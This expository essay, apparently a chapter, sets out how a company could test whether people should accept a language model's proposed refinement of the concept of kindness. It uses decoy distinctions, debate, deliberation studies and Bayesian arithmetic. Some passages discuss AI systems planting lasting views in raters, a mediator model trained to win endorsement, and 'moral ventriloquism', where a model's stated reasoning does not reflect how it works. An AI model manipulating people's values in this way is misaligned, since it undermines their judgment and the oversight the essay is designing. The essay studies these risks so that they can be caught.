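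The tester should choose an opponent at least as strong as this one, which offers another explanation for the raters' unease about the neighbor who pays the bills: she may never have asked what he wanted. If the opponent only called the model's distinction harsh, the raters might endorse the distinction because they had no other explanation for their unease.

Each side then gets one short reply. The defender can answer that a father who made sure his children never learned to cook *would* be less kind, and that the neighbor could teach the widower and still come for coffee. The opponent can answer that the neighbor isn't keeping anyone from learning, and that she may stop visiting once she has no task to come for. Half the raters hear the case for the distinction first, and the rest hear the case against it first. Before deciding, they note which facts each side relied on and which of its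 points the other side left unanswered, much as Liu and colleagues suggest.

The reader ends by asking the raters to score four new versions of the story, rather than asking who won. In each version, a neighbor pays the bills every month. The table shows which scores would fit each concept of kindness.

| The widower and his neighbor | Concern and relief are all that count | Any dependence counts against her | Dependence counts only if he is able and willing to learn | Attention to what he needs and wants counts |
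|---|---|---|---|---|
| He has dementia and cannot learn, as she has found out | Full marks | Lower | Full marks | Full marks |
| He could learn, but asks her to keep coming for the company | Full marks | Lower | Full marks | Full marks |
| He would gladly learn, and she never asked | Full marks | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| He would gladly learn, but after a real effort to find out she wrongly believes he can't | Full marks | Lower | Lower | Full marks |

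The last row, the earlier case of the honest mistake, separates the amended version of the model's line from the concept the opponent offered. If Ines gives lower marks only in the third row, the company shouldn't count her as endorsing a line about dependence, even if she says she agrees with the model. If a rater fits none of the columns, the tester should record that too.

The tester then has to run the same script for known refinements and decoys, with an equally capable opponent each time. Suppose that when the model explained alone, raters endorsed 14 of 20 refinements and 12 of 20 decoys, a ratio of 1.17, as in the earlier weak case. If they endorse 12 refinements and 4 decoys after hearing both sides, the ratio rises to 3, and an endorsement raises a belief from 0.3 to 0.56. If they endorse 7 refinements and 6 decoys, the ratio is still 1.17, so the opponent has made the raters harder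 to persuade, but their agreement is no better as evidence.

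## Choosing the people, the time and the setting

The company now has a script, an opponent and a set of decoys. It still has to decide who the raters will be, how long they will think, whether they will talk to one another, and when to ask for their final scores. Researchers and philosophers recommend several conditions for trustworthy deliberation, each meant to prevent a particular failure, but some of the most intuitive conditions have the least evidence to support them.

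### Time to think

A rater who answers at once may react to the tone of an explanation before considering its reasons. If extra time corrects this, waiting should increase the advantage of good arguments over bad ones. Paxton, Ungar and Greene reported such a result in 2012. They had 142 volunteers from a Harvard pool read about an adult brother and sister who have consensual sex once, using two kinds of contraception.

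The participants then read a strong or a weak argument that the siblings had done nothing wrong. The strong argument was that disgust at incest probably evolved to prevent the birth of children with poor chances of survival, so it is no reason to condemn a couple who could not conceive. The weak argument was that sex expresses love, so more sex between siblings would mean more love in the world. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one only among people who had extra time to think.

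This result has not held up, although a delay with such an effect would be very useful in an endorsement test, at least where the decoys have the weaker arguments. Sýkora, Herec and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Reflektování a usuzování v morálním rozhodování* with 347 Czech and Slovak students, who answered on their phones after lectures. The table gives their average ratings of the siblings' behavior, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

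| Time to think | Weak argument | Strong argument | Advantage of the strong argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.37 | 2.52 | 0.15 |
| Two minutes | 2.23 | 2.37 | 0.14 |

The extra time did not change the strong argument's advantage. An effect as large as the original, relative to the spread of the ratings, would have added about 1.2 points to that advantage. The published averages imply a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.6 to 0.6 points for the change.

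*Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) adds a second replication with 717 students. The strong argument did very slightly better overall, but again it did no better after two minutes than at once. The researchers preregistered both experiments. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, a page in an online atlas of replications, records two more failed replications of findings from the 2012 paper. At least one was of that paper's other experiment, in which solving trick math problems had seemed to make people favor the greater good.

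These failures remove the main evidence that a short delay helps, but they don't show that time is useless. The most common rating in the first replication was 1, and Sýkora and colleagues suggest that their students held firmer views than the original sample. Raters who have never thought about the difference between paying a widower's bills and teaching him to pay them may be easier to persuade. The delay was also only two minutes, and a longer one, such as a night's sleep, might still help.

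Asking people to reflect may also affect which distinctions they accept. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a study in which thinking about the reasons for a choice made people more sensitive to moral norms but not to consequences. If that holds more widely, reflection would help a distinction that appeals to a rule more than one that appeals to consequences.

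### Expert raters

Another common proposal is to ask people who are good at moral reasoning, most obviously moral philosophers, since they should be harder to sway with irrelevant details such as the order in which cases are presented. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of familiar moral cases affected philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's.

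*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* then looked for conditions under which philosophers would do better. The study recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics from other fields. Half of each group were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

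Everyone rated the switch case, here with a runaway boxcar instead of a trolley, on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). The average rating was 3.2 when this case came first and 4.2 when it followed a case of pushing or dropping someone into the boxcar's path. The share who gave the switch the same rating as pushing was 24 percent when the switch came first and 45 percent when it came second.

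Philosophers shifted about as much as everyone else, including those who said they already had a stable opinion or were experts on these cases. Wording also affected people's answers. In one scenario, a disease threatens 800 people, and the choice is between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-four chance of saving all 800. In scenarios like this, 32 percent of philosophers took the gamble when the options were described by how many people would be saved, and 79 percent when they were described by how many would die. The figures for other academics were 43 and 83 percent.

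People told to reflect took roughly twice as long, but this didn't reduce any of these effects. 39 percent of them gave their two boxcar cases the same rating, compared with 54 percent of the rest. In an endorsement test, accepting a distinction includes giving the two neighbors different scores, so asking raters to reflect could raise acceptance of decoys as well as refinements. A tester should therefore give the same instructions for every distinction, and randomize the order of the two stories as well as the order of the arguments.

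The evidence against philosophers is somewhat mixed. In the 2012 experiment, order also affected which general principles they endorsed, but this effect did not replicate for the principle that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested five kinds of framing and found that one significantly affected moral philosophers and two significantly affected laypeople. The overall difference between the groups was not significant, and Horvath and Wiegmann point out that nobody can tell without testing where philosophers will do better.

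Philosophers may still be useful for writing the opposing arguments, but for scoring, knowledge of the situation seems more relevant than skill in argument. A district nurse may know how many widowers who learn online banking still manage it a year later, and can correct a rater who assumes that they all do. None of these experiments tested that kind of expertise, and a nurse who has spent years making visits also has a stake in the answer.

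### Talking it over

A rater thinking alone can miss a consideration that someone else would have raised. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas described the conditions for a fair exchange of arguments. The discussion includes everyone who could contribute something relevant and gives them all an equal chance to speak. They mean what they say, and nobody is under pressure, so people change their minds only because of better arguments. No real discussion fully meets these conditions. A language model taking part would make at least two of them harder to meet, because it is more fluent than most raters and may argue for a view it doesn't hold.

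James Fishkin's *deliberative polls* are among the most careful attempts to come close. The organizers survey a random sample, bring them together to discuss balanced material, and survey them again. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on a poll of 526 registered American voters who spent a long weekend in Dallas in 2019. They read briefings that experts with opposing views had checked, talked in groups of about 13, and questioned panels of rival experts. Another 844 people answered the same survey questions without attending.

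Of the 47 policy proposals, 26 had sharply divided Republicans from Democrats. The parties' average positions moved closer together on 22 of these, while the comparison group hardly changed. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 percent, and Democratic support for giving every newborn a government-funded bond fell from 62 to 21 percent. In some earlier polls, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all, so the discussion itself seems to matter.

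These are large changes, but refugee policy has no known right answers to check them against, and two parties can move closer together while both move away from the better answer. The roughly 40 small groups also had the same briefings and experts, so a slant the checkers missed could have moved them all the same way.

Discussion can also make agreement weaker evidence. According to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "law of group polarization", people who talk with others of similar views tend to move further in the direction they already lean. Fishkin and colleagues describe two causes. Members of such a group hear mostly arguments for their own side, because more people can supply them. They also compare themselves with the others and adjust their views to fit in. The poll's organizers tried to counter the first cause with balanced materials and random groups, and the second by collecting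 final answers in confidential questionnaires, with no show of hands.

Without such precautions, discussion could greatly increase agreement while barely improving the test's ability to separate refinements from decoys. Suppose that before any discussion 70 percent of raters accept a typical refinement and 60 percent accept a typical decoy, a ratio of 1.17. The tester divides them at random into groups of 13, and every group unanimously adopts its initial majority view. Acceptance then rises to 94 percent for refinements and 77 percent for decoys, but the ratio rises only to 1.22. Conformity would help if most raters had initially rejected the decoys. If only 40 percent had accepted them before discussion, acceptance of decoys would fall to 23 percent, and the ratio would rise from 1.75 to about 4.

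### An AI that drafts the agreement

A language model can also mediate between people without taking a side. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) introduces one such mediator, the Habermas Machine. The members of a small group, usually five people, first write their opinions on a question in private. One model drafts many group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The machine then uses these predicted rankings to simulate an election and pick the best drafts. The members rank those drafts, criticize the winner and receive revised versions.

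Group members preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. The human mediators were ordinary participants with some training and a bonus for winning. The researchers also measured each group's agreement as the gap between the percentages for and against a position. After mediation, this gap widened by about eight points on average, but it did not change in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions.

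The machine is a problem for an endorsement test because its developers trained it to write statements the group will endorse, so endorsement is weak evidence of their merit. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may endorse a statement as a fair record of the discussion without fully agreeing with it. A skilled mediator might get Ines and Tomas to accept that "kind help considers what a person needs in the long run". Both could accept this and still disagree about whether the neighbor who pays the bills should lose marks. The tester should ask for scores on the stories after any such agreement.

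The machine also can't check facts, so a group that shares a false belief may receive a well-written statement of it. Opinions also drifted somewhat toward the majority. Of the rounds that began with disagreement, the majority grew in 29 to 32 percent and the minority in 20 to 26 percent. The revised statements, however, gave minority views slightly more weight than their share of the group.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* notes that there has been much speculation about such tools and relatively little measurement. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, calls the statistical findings sound but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in a deliberation. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, asks whether an automated process could bring the benefits of deliberation to people outside the small samples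 that pollsters can afford.

A more recent method could help a tester see why a group changed its mind. In *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a language model reads the transcripts of a deliberation and records which side each statement takes, how well the speaker supports it and whether it adds anything new. The researchers then relate these results to changes in each group's opinions. A tester could do the same with groups discussing the two neighbors. If groups shift most after hearing new and well-supported points, their agreement is more likely to reflect reasons. If the shift depends mainly on how many people spoke for one side, it looks more like conformity.

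### Agreement between separate settings

The members of a large group can all make the same mistake, so the tester can run the test in several settings that have as little in common as possible. In one, the model explains the distinction. In another, a person prepares the explanation without seeing the model's. A third uses different stories and reverses the order of the arguments. In a fourth, the raters never interact with the model or read anything it wrote.

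Suppose that people in any one setting endorse a refinement with probability 0.7, and a distinction that is not a refinement with probability 0.3. If the distinction's merit is the only shared influence on endorsement across the four settings, endorsement in all four has a likelihood ratio of (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30. That would raise the probability that the distinction is a refinement from 0.3 to 0.93. Adding more raters to one setting could not do this, since they would all share that setting's influences.

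The gain depends heavily on the settings being independent. Suppose that one time in ten, a shared influence, such as a moving detail that every explainer uses, leads everyone in every setting to endorse the distinction, whatever its merit. The other nine times, the settings are independent, and the chance of endorsement in each is 2/3 for a refinement and 2/9 for anything else, which keeps the overall rates at 0.7 and 0.3.

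| Result | Likelihood ratio if only merit connects the settings | Likelihood ratio if a shared influence decides one test in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement in the only setting | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Endorsement in all four settings | 30 | 2.7 |
| Endorsement in all ten settings | about 4,800 | 1.2 |

With the shared influence, four endorsements are barely better evidence than one that the distinction is an improvement, and ten are worse. Even a real improvement would usually be rejected in at least one of ten independent settings, so endorsement in all ten suggests that something other than merit influenced them all. A tester who gets this result should look for what the settings had in common before counting it in the distinction's favor.

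The virtual citizens' assembly that Tessler and colleagues ran is a partial example. A representative sample of 200 people from the UK discussed the same nine questions in separate small groups. On five questions, the groups tended to move in the same direction. For instance, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent. But every group used the same AI. The researchers found no sign that its statements moved people by leaning toward one side, though their check could miss a statement that took no side but made one side's reasons sound better.

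Raters who never talk to the model are therefore especially valuable. Some could have a person explain the distinction to them, and others could be given a dozen stories about help and discuss which neighbors were kinder. If the second group begins to separate paying from teaching, the idea didn't come from an explainer. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence against the distinction, since people may need someone to point out a difference they have never considered. The tester should also record how often such groups arrive at the decoys.

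### Waiting, then telling people what happened

Asking raters again after two weeks guards against passing moods and polite agreement. It doesn't guard well against views the AI has planted, since Lyu and colleagues' two chatbots produced lasting shifts toward conflicting principles. A rater who has accepted a bad distinction about kindness will rarely meet a fact that refutes it, and the distinction may feel more like her own each time she uses it.

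Changes in people's views can also fade after a good deliberation. According to Stanford CDDRL's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, the weekend in Dallas affected people's policy views significantly only in the short term, although it still affected turnout and voting nearly a year later. Perhaps the effect on their views faded because the participants went home to the friends and news sources that had shaped their earlier opinions. Two weeks and a year aren't comparable, but a tester who judged only by persistence might trust the chatbots more than the balanced briefings.

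Unlike waiting, disclosure tests whether a belief survives an understanding of where it came from. This is Williams's test, and it requires the tester to give raters something specific to understand. The general warnings that Ibrahim and colleagues tried lowered people's trust in a chatbot but did not detectably reduce its influence. It would be more useful to tell Ines how many drafts the writers tried, what the strongest omitted point was, and that the same reader persuaded 58 of 100 other raters of the opposite view. The last fact would give her a reason to doubt the method that persuaded her, even if she has nothing against AI.

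To measure what disclosure adds, the tester can give it to a random half of the raters after two weeks. Suppose that without disclosure, 66 percent of raters still accept a typical refinement and 55 percent a typical decoy, while with it the figures are 60 and 30 percent. Raters are then 1.2 times as likely to accept the refinement as the decoy without disclosure, and twice as likely with it, so disclosure has helped them separate good distinctions from bad ones. If acceptance of both had fallen by the same proportion, disclosure would only have made them suspicious. The debriefing by Costello and colleagues comes closest to an experiment on this, but it rebutted false claims about conspiracies, and its participants had not accepted a moral distinction.

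### When the people most affected disagree

All of these conditions concern how people deliberate, and a test can meet them while leaving out the people most affected. The Dallas poll included a proposal to make undocumented immigrants return to their home countries before applying to come back legally. Republican support for it fell from 79 to 40 percent. The sample consisted of registered voters, so no undocumented immigrants took part, although Fishkin and colleagues note that many participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances and that their perspectives came up.

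The distinction about dependence also affects some people more than others. Suppose that 12 of the company's 100 raters rely on someone's regular help with shopping or bills. Seventy raters accept the distinction, but only 3 of these 12 do, compared with 67 of the other 88. One of the 12, Ruth, says that the model treats her need for help as a flaw in the kindness of the woman who provides it.

The tester should first find out what Ruth rejects. If she can't learn to do the task herself, the amended distinction, which covers only people who are able and willing to learn, doesn't apply to her helper. She may accept it once she hears this. The tester also needs more raters like her. With 3 acceptances out of 12, the true rate could be from about 5 to 57 percent. Recruiting 100 people who depend on help would narrow that range considerably, and the tester could still report their answers separately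 from those of a representative sample.

If the disagreement remains, the tester can put Ruth's reason to the other raters. If their acceptance then falls from 76 to 50 percent, many of them had agreed without considering what she knows. If it stays at 76 percent, the evidential view gives no simple rule for choosing between the groups. Ruth knows more about depending on someone, but she also has a motive to think well of her helper, and people sometimes adapt to arrangements they would not have chosen. The majority has motives too, since many people fear dependence or would rather teach a relative than visit every month.

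Someone who holds the constitutive view must decide whose agreement makes a distinction better. Habermas held that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a fair discussion, so Ruth's objection could block it. One can reply that he was writing about norms for action, while a concept of kindness is only descriptive. That reply is weaker when a company uses the concept to grade a model's answers, because the model may advise thousands of helpers to stop coming every month.

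Giving every affected person a veto would probably block most refinements, since almost any new distinction makes someone's conduct look worse. Counting every rater equally lets a large group with little at stake outvote the few people the result affects most. It seems best to treat a strong objection from those few as a reason to narrow or postpone the distinction, unless the others can answer it in terms the objectors recognize as fair. The tester should write down whichever rule she chooses before seeing the votes.

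### Which conditions to put first

Few companies can take every precaution, so the list below ranks them by how much a tester should rely on them. Experiments have mostly produced evidence against conditions that once looked promising, so the precautions near the top of the list depend more on argument than those at the bottom do.

1. Separate settings, with different explainers and some raters who never meet the model. This rests on argument, mainly the arithmetic of shared errors.
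2. Random order of the stories and of the arguments. Experiments show large order effects, even among experts.
3. Enough raters from among the people most affected, with their answers reported separately. This rests on argument.
4. Balanced material and confidential final scores. Experiments show that deliberation with both can change opinions and reduce division, but the claim that it leads to better judgments rests on argument.
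5. Specific disclosure of how the explanation influenced people, with a comparison group. This rests on argument, as experiments have tested only general warnings and the correction of false claims.
6. Discussion in mixed groups. Experiments show that it changes minds, but not that it helps people reject worse distinctions.
7. A second round of scores after two weeks. Experiments show that views pushed in opposite directions can both last that long.
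8. A few minutes to reflect. The experiment that supported this failed to replicate, and in another, reflection did not reduce order or framing effects.
9. Training in philosophy. Experiments have found little or no protection against the order and wording of cases.

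## Reaching a verdict

Suppose the raters hear both sides and endorse the amended distinction, which treats help as less kind if it leaves someone dependent who is able and willing to learn. With the same script, they endorse 14 of 20 known refinements and 7 of 20 decoys, so they are twice as likely to endorse a refinement as a decoy. Their endorsement therefore raises the tester's probability that the amended distinction is a refinement from 0.3 to only 0.46. The tester needs other kinds of evidence before the company changes how its model scores kindness.

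### Whether people can use the distinction

A rater can agree with a distinction without being able to explain or apply it. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, treats understanding why something is right or wrong as a set of abilities. Ines understands why teaching the widower was kinder if she can follow someone's explanation of it, explain it in her own words, conclude that it was kinder from the fact that he can now manage alone, and give that fact as the reason when told the conclusion. She also needs to be able to draw both inferences in a similar case, such as that of a woman who drives her sister to work every day instead of helping her get a license.

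Hills holds that nobody can understand why teaching was kinder unless it really was. People can learn to explain and apply a bad distinction, just as they can learn to cast horoscopes correctly, so a test of these abilities can't establish understanding in her full sense. But people who use a distinction have to confront its consequences. Under the decoy from earlier, help is less kind when the recipient is unlikely to repay it. A rater who accepted this about the widower must now also give a lower kindness rating to a woman who pulls a tourist out of a river and never sees him again, and many raters would give up the decoy instead.

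The tester can give raters ten new stories that don't involve widowers or bills. For each story, raters say what the distinction implies and, separately, whether they agree with that result. They also describe a case where the distinction should not apply. A distinction passes this *application test* only if most raters apply it correctly, accept the results, and can name a sensible limit, because correct application alone shows only that they have learned it.

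Hills compares these abilities to know-how, which people usually acquire by practice rather than by being told. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can also produce moral understanding, if the listener cooperates with the speaker and doesn't simply defer. So before the test, raters should get practice stories and a chance to ask questions for both decoys and refinements.

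The model should take the test too. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) discusses the "facsimile problem", which Haas and colleagues identified. The way language models work does not guarantee that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning in it. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* suggests that training may teach models the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning, and calls this "moral ventriloquism". The proposed check is to challenge each step of the model's argument, because an imitation is expected to break down. The model fails if it states an exception for people who cannot learn but still marks down the neighbor of the man with dementia.

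### People who never heard the model

The distinction also gains support if people arrive at it without hearing the model's case. This evidence can come from groups of raters who only read stories, or from older writing. In the twelfth century, for example, the Jewish philosopher Maimonides ranked eight levels of charity, the highest being a gift, loan, partnership or job that frees someone from having to ask others for help.

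Maimonides's support for the distinction is weaker than it seems, even though no AI influenced him. The model learned from human writing and may have picked up the idea from his tradition, in which case it did not reach the idea independently. He was also ranking forms of charity, and someone who considers self-reliance a separate value from kindness could accept his whole ranking. The tester needs people who lower their *kindness* score without prompting. She should also search just as hard for old support for the decoys, since proverbs about returning favors are easy to find.

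### Predictions

Some distinctions imply predictions. If dependence is bad for people who could have learned, many of them should later wish that someone had taught them. To test this, a charity could take widowers who are willing to learn, randomly give each either lessons or monthly help, and interview them a year later. Without random assignment, the frailer men would probably receive more of the monthly help, and their frailty could explain any difference.

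The interviewer should ask each man whether he would have preferred the other kind of help, and how kind his helper was. If, for example, 45 percent of the men who received monthly help wish they had been taught, while only 10 percent of the men who were taught wish someone had just paid the bills, that would confirm a factual part of the model's case. But if both groups rate their helpers as equally kind, the men are separating what was good for them from what was kind, as the model's opponent does.

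Regret is also an imperfect measure, since people get used to their arrangements. Some distinctions, such as the one between lying and misleading, may not lead to any clear prediction, but that is no reason to reject them.

### A field with an answer key

These tests would be much stronger if there were an independent way to check judgments about kindness, as there is for chess moves. AlphaZero, a program made by DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's internal activity for concepts that lead to a plan of several moves. They kept the concepts that another AI could learn and that contained something absent from human games, then taught some of them to four leading grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik.

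Each grandmaster solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In total, there were 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 out of 52 after it. No comparison group tried the new puzzles without a lesson, so some of the improvement may have come from the new puzzles being easier. The teaching also failed for at least one concept. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle on that concept before the lesson, but rejected the right move in another afterward.

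The experiment counted an answer as "correct" if it matched AlphaZero's move, so it measured agreement with the machine. A company would measure the same thing if it checked whether Ines's scores had moved toward the model's. Agreement is a reasonable measure in chess, because AlphaZero wins games and nobody disputes who won. The grandmasters called some of the ideas "clever", but the case for those ideas didn't depend on their approval.

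Ethics has no equivalent of winning the game. A tester can check whether people have learned the distinction about dependence and whether its factual claims are true, but no result that everyone must accept shows whether a neighbor who leaves the widower dependent should be rated 4.2 or 5.9.

### Trusting a model because it reasons well elsewhere

Perhaps people could rely on a model's judgment about values if it had first proved reliable on questions with known answers. The researcher Carl Shulman proposed something like this in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization. Developers would write down rules of good reasoning, such as asking how one would judge a case if the interested parties swapped places. They would train AIs to follow different rules and see which rules worked best on questions with known answers. The final list should be short, so that nobody can slip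 in the answers they want. Developers would also train an AI to try to deceive them while obeying the rules, and check that it fails. AIs that follow the rules that passed these tests would then work on questions about ethics.

Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, calls this "the Carl plan" and considers it arguably the most promising way to get good philosophy from AI. The AIs might differ, for example, in how much weight they give to intuitions or to simple theories. If AIs with very different approaches reached similar answers, that would be further evidence that the answers were right.

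Some faults of reasoning, such as contradicting oneself or ignoring inconvenient evidence, are faults in any subject. A model that reliably avoids them deserves more trust on factual questions, such as whether widowers who learn online banking keep using it, and on whether its own case is consistent.

But good reasoning may differ between science and ethics, as Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges. In science it may mostly mean favoring simple theories that fit the data, while in ethics it may also require the right starting intuitions. Queloz (2025) gives a more specific reason for doubt in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, arguing that truths about values may not fit together the way facts about the world do. Facts support one another, so a reasoner can often work out a missing one. If the only cross on a tic-tac-toe grid is in the middle row, but not in the center or on the right,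 it must be on the left. But someone can know that relief and self-reliance are both good and still not know how to score the neighbor who provides only one of them.

*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes the fault to how today's AI systems are built rather than to the subject of ethics. If so, better systems might overcome it, but they would still face a problem that Carlsmith raises. Ethics never provides the kind of feedback that a failed forecast does, and the way humans extend moral concepts may be unique to them. An AI could reason flawlessly from a slightly different concept of honesty, which Carlsmith calls "schmonesty", and reach conclusions that people would not accept.

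The evidence on whether the skill transfers is limited. *MoReBench* (2025), which tested leading models on 1,000 moral scenarios using over 23,000 criteria written by philosophers, found weaknesses that were hard to predict from the models' size or their scores on other reasoning tests. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, reply that the test underestimated the models. They gave three leading models the philosophers' task of listing the points a good answer should cover. The models' lists included 84 to 89 percent of the philosophers' points, while the same models' ordinary answers had scored 68 to 72 percent.

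This suggests that much of the shortfall comes from how the question was asked. But LLaMA 3.2 3B, a very small model, captured 81 percent on the same task, so the measure barely separates weak models from strong ones. Listing the relevant points is also different from weighing them, as Zhu and Lazar acknowledge. People who disagree about the two neighbors mostly disagree about how to weigh those points.

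A discussion of the Carl plan on the website of Forethought, the research group that published the essay, suggests also testing AIs on ethical cases where people are confident of the answer, and asking whether the AIs' rules of reasoning are plausible in themselves. The tester can do something like the first by checking the model's record on value distinctions. If 12 of its 40 comparable past distinctions turned out to be refinements, that would justify a starting probability of 0.3 that a new one is a refinement. A good record in mathematics should raise this figure only to the extent that such records have predicted success with value distinctions.

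### Putting the evidence together

Suppose the amended distinction also passes the application test, along with 12 of the 20 refinements and 4 of the 20 decoys. The test therefore has a ratio of 3. If the two results are independent apart from the distinction's merit, the tester can multiply their ratios:

(3/7) × 2 × 3 = 18/7

These odds correspond to a probability of 18/25, or 0.72. But a catchy slogan may both lead raters to endorse a decoy and make it easier for them to apply. The tester therefore has to check how many of the endorsed decoys also pass the application test.

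Suppose that every distinction that passed was one the raters had endorsed. Then 12 of the 14 endorsed refinements passed (86 percent), and 4 of the 7 endorsed decoys (57 percent). Once she knows that raters endorsed a distinction, the application test adds a ratio of only 86/57, or 1.5:

(3/7) × 2 × 1.5 = 9/7

Her belief is now 9/16, or 0.56.

| Result | Refinements, of 20 | Decoys, of 20 | Ratio | Belief, starting from 0.3 |
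|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed | 14 | 7 | 2 | 0.46 |
| Passed the application test | 12 | 4 | 3 | 0.56 |
| Both, if independent | 8.4 on average | 1.4 on average | 6 | 0.72 |
| Both, if only endorsed distinctions pass | 12 | 4 | 3 | 0.56 |

In the last row, endorsement adds no evidence beyond the application test, because raters had endorsed every distinction that passed it. Using different raters for each test would reduce the overlap, though the same explanation could still mislead both groups. The samples are also small. With 12 refinements and 4 decoys, the 95 percent interval for the ratio runs from about 1.2 to 7.7, so the belief could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.77.

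### How sure is sure enough

Whether 0.56 is enough depends on what the company stands to gain or lose. Let *G* be the gain from adopting the distinction if it is a refinement, and *L* the loss from adopting it if it is not, both compared with leaving the concept alone. If *p* is the probability that it is a refinement, adopting it brings an expected benefit of

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

This is positive when

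*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*).

For permanent adoption, the loss is probably larger than the gain. The new scores could affect thousands of helpers, and later models may learn from them. After a few years, few raters may remember the old concept well enough to notice what went wrong. If *L* is three times *G*, the threshold is 0.75, so permanent adoption fails at 0.56 and would fail even at 0.72.

A reversible trial puts less at stake. If its possible loss and gain are about equal, the threshold is 0.5, so a belief of 0.56 is enough. This agrees with Carlsmith's view that people get philosophical questions wrong all the time and life goes on, and that the gravest mistakes are the more permanent ones.

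The company has to make sure it can reverse the trial. It should set an end date, keep the old scores, leave some users on the old concept and avoid training new models on the trial's results. Some effects may last anyway, since a neighbor who stops visiting on the model's advice may not start again when the trial ends, and people may keep their changed views. If these effects make the loss one and a half times the gain, the threshold rises to 0.6 and the trial no longer passes.

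The tester cannot measure *L* and *G* without judging how bad it is for a widower to lose his visitor. She should ask people who depend on help how bad such a loss is, and set both figures before she sees the results.

### Refusing a real refinement

A cautious company can also make the opposite mistake. People may reject a good distinction because they are used to the old one. After their lessons, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. Schut and colleagues suspect that the players fell back on familiar strategies.

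People may also refuse because they have something to lose. Shulman recalls scholars who defended the claims of the monarch who paid them. He also mentions people who argued against admitting women to a profession by claiming that women did not want to enter it, though nobody would have needed to keep them out if that had been true.

He notes that opponents of women's rights always relied on false factual claims as well as claims about values. The tester should therefore ask raters why they reject the distinction and check any factual claims they make. Suppose Petra has filled in her uncle's forms every month for years and says that men his age can't learn to do it. The tester can show her figures on how many do and ask again.

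The tester can also measure how much weaker the evidence from a rejection is when the distinction criticizes the people rejecting it. Suppose raters normally endorse 70 percent of refinements and 10 percent of decoys, but only 35 percent and 5 percent when a distinction implies that they have behaved badly. A rejection normally lowers a belief of 0.3 to about 0.13, as before. When the distinction criticizes the raters, the ratio for a rejection is 65/95, which lowers the belief only to about 0.23.

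A company that wants its model to be right could dismiss every rejection as prejudice. To prevent this, the tester should decide how to discount rejections before seeing the votes, and apply the same discount to rejections of decoys.

### Distinctions that people cannot follow

A more capable model may draw a distinction that depends on dozens of features, so that no rater can explain it or apply it to a new case. Raters who accept such a distinction are only deferring to the model. If they would accept a decoy just as readily, their endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability that the distinction is better stays at 0.3.

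Deferring to others about morality isn't always wrong. In an example from the philosopher Karen Jones that Hills discusses, Peter is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognizing all but the most obvious cases. Jones thinks that when women tell him a man is sexist, he should believe them even if he cannot see why. Hills agrees that such trust is sometimes right, but considers it less than ideal because Peter doesn't grasp the reasons. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) likewise accepts that testimony at best gives people moral knowledge without understanding, but sees no reason to disregard testimony known to be reliable.

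Peter has good grounds for trusting the women. They have sometimes explained a subtle case to him, and he could then see that they were right. There are also several of them, each with her own experience of sexism. People may have no such grounds for trusting a model that draws a distinction about kindness they can't understand. UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham publication, quotes the philosopher Joshua May on studies in which many people preferred an AI's ethical reasoning to human reasoning, but the popularity of an AI's reasoning can't replace such grounds.

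The model could build the same kind of record. It would judge difficult cases before people had worked through them, and the tester would later compare its answers with the conclusions people reached without its help. If it were right in 27 of 30 cases, that would be some reason to trust it about the next one. But cases that people can eventually work out may differ from those that nobody ever will, so the record is a weaker guide to the unsolved cases, where people need it most.

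Carlsmith warns that people may have to rely on such judgments about manipulation anyway, but a company that scores kindness can usually wait. Meanwhile, it can use the model's distinction to choose cases for a person to review, without changing any scores.

### Four possible verdicts

The tester should not have to choose between full adoption and rejection.

| Verdict | When it fits | For the two neighbors |
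|---|---|---|
| Adopt | Belief is above the threshold for permanent use, and the company has answered serious objections from the people most affected | The model scores kindness by the new line, and later models learn from those scores |
| Try reversibly | Belief is above the threshold for a trial but too low for permanent use | Some users get the new scores for six months, and the company keeps the old ones |
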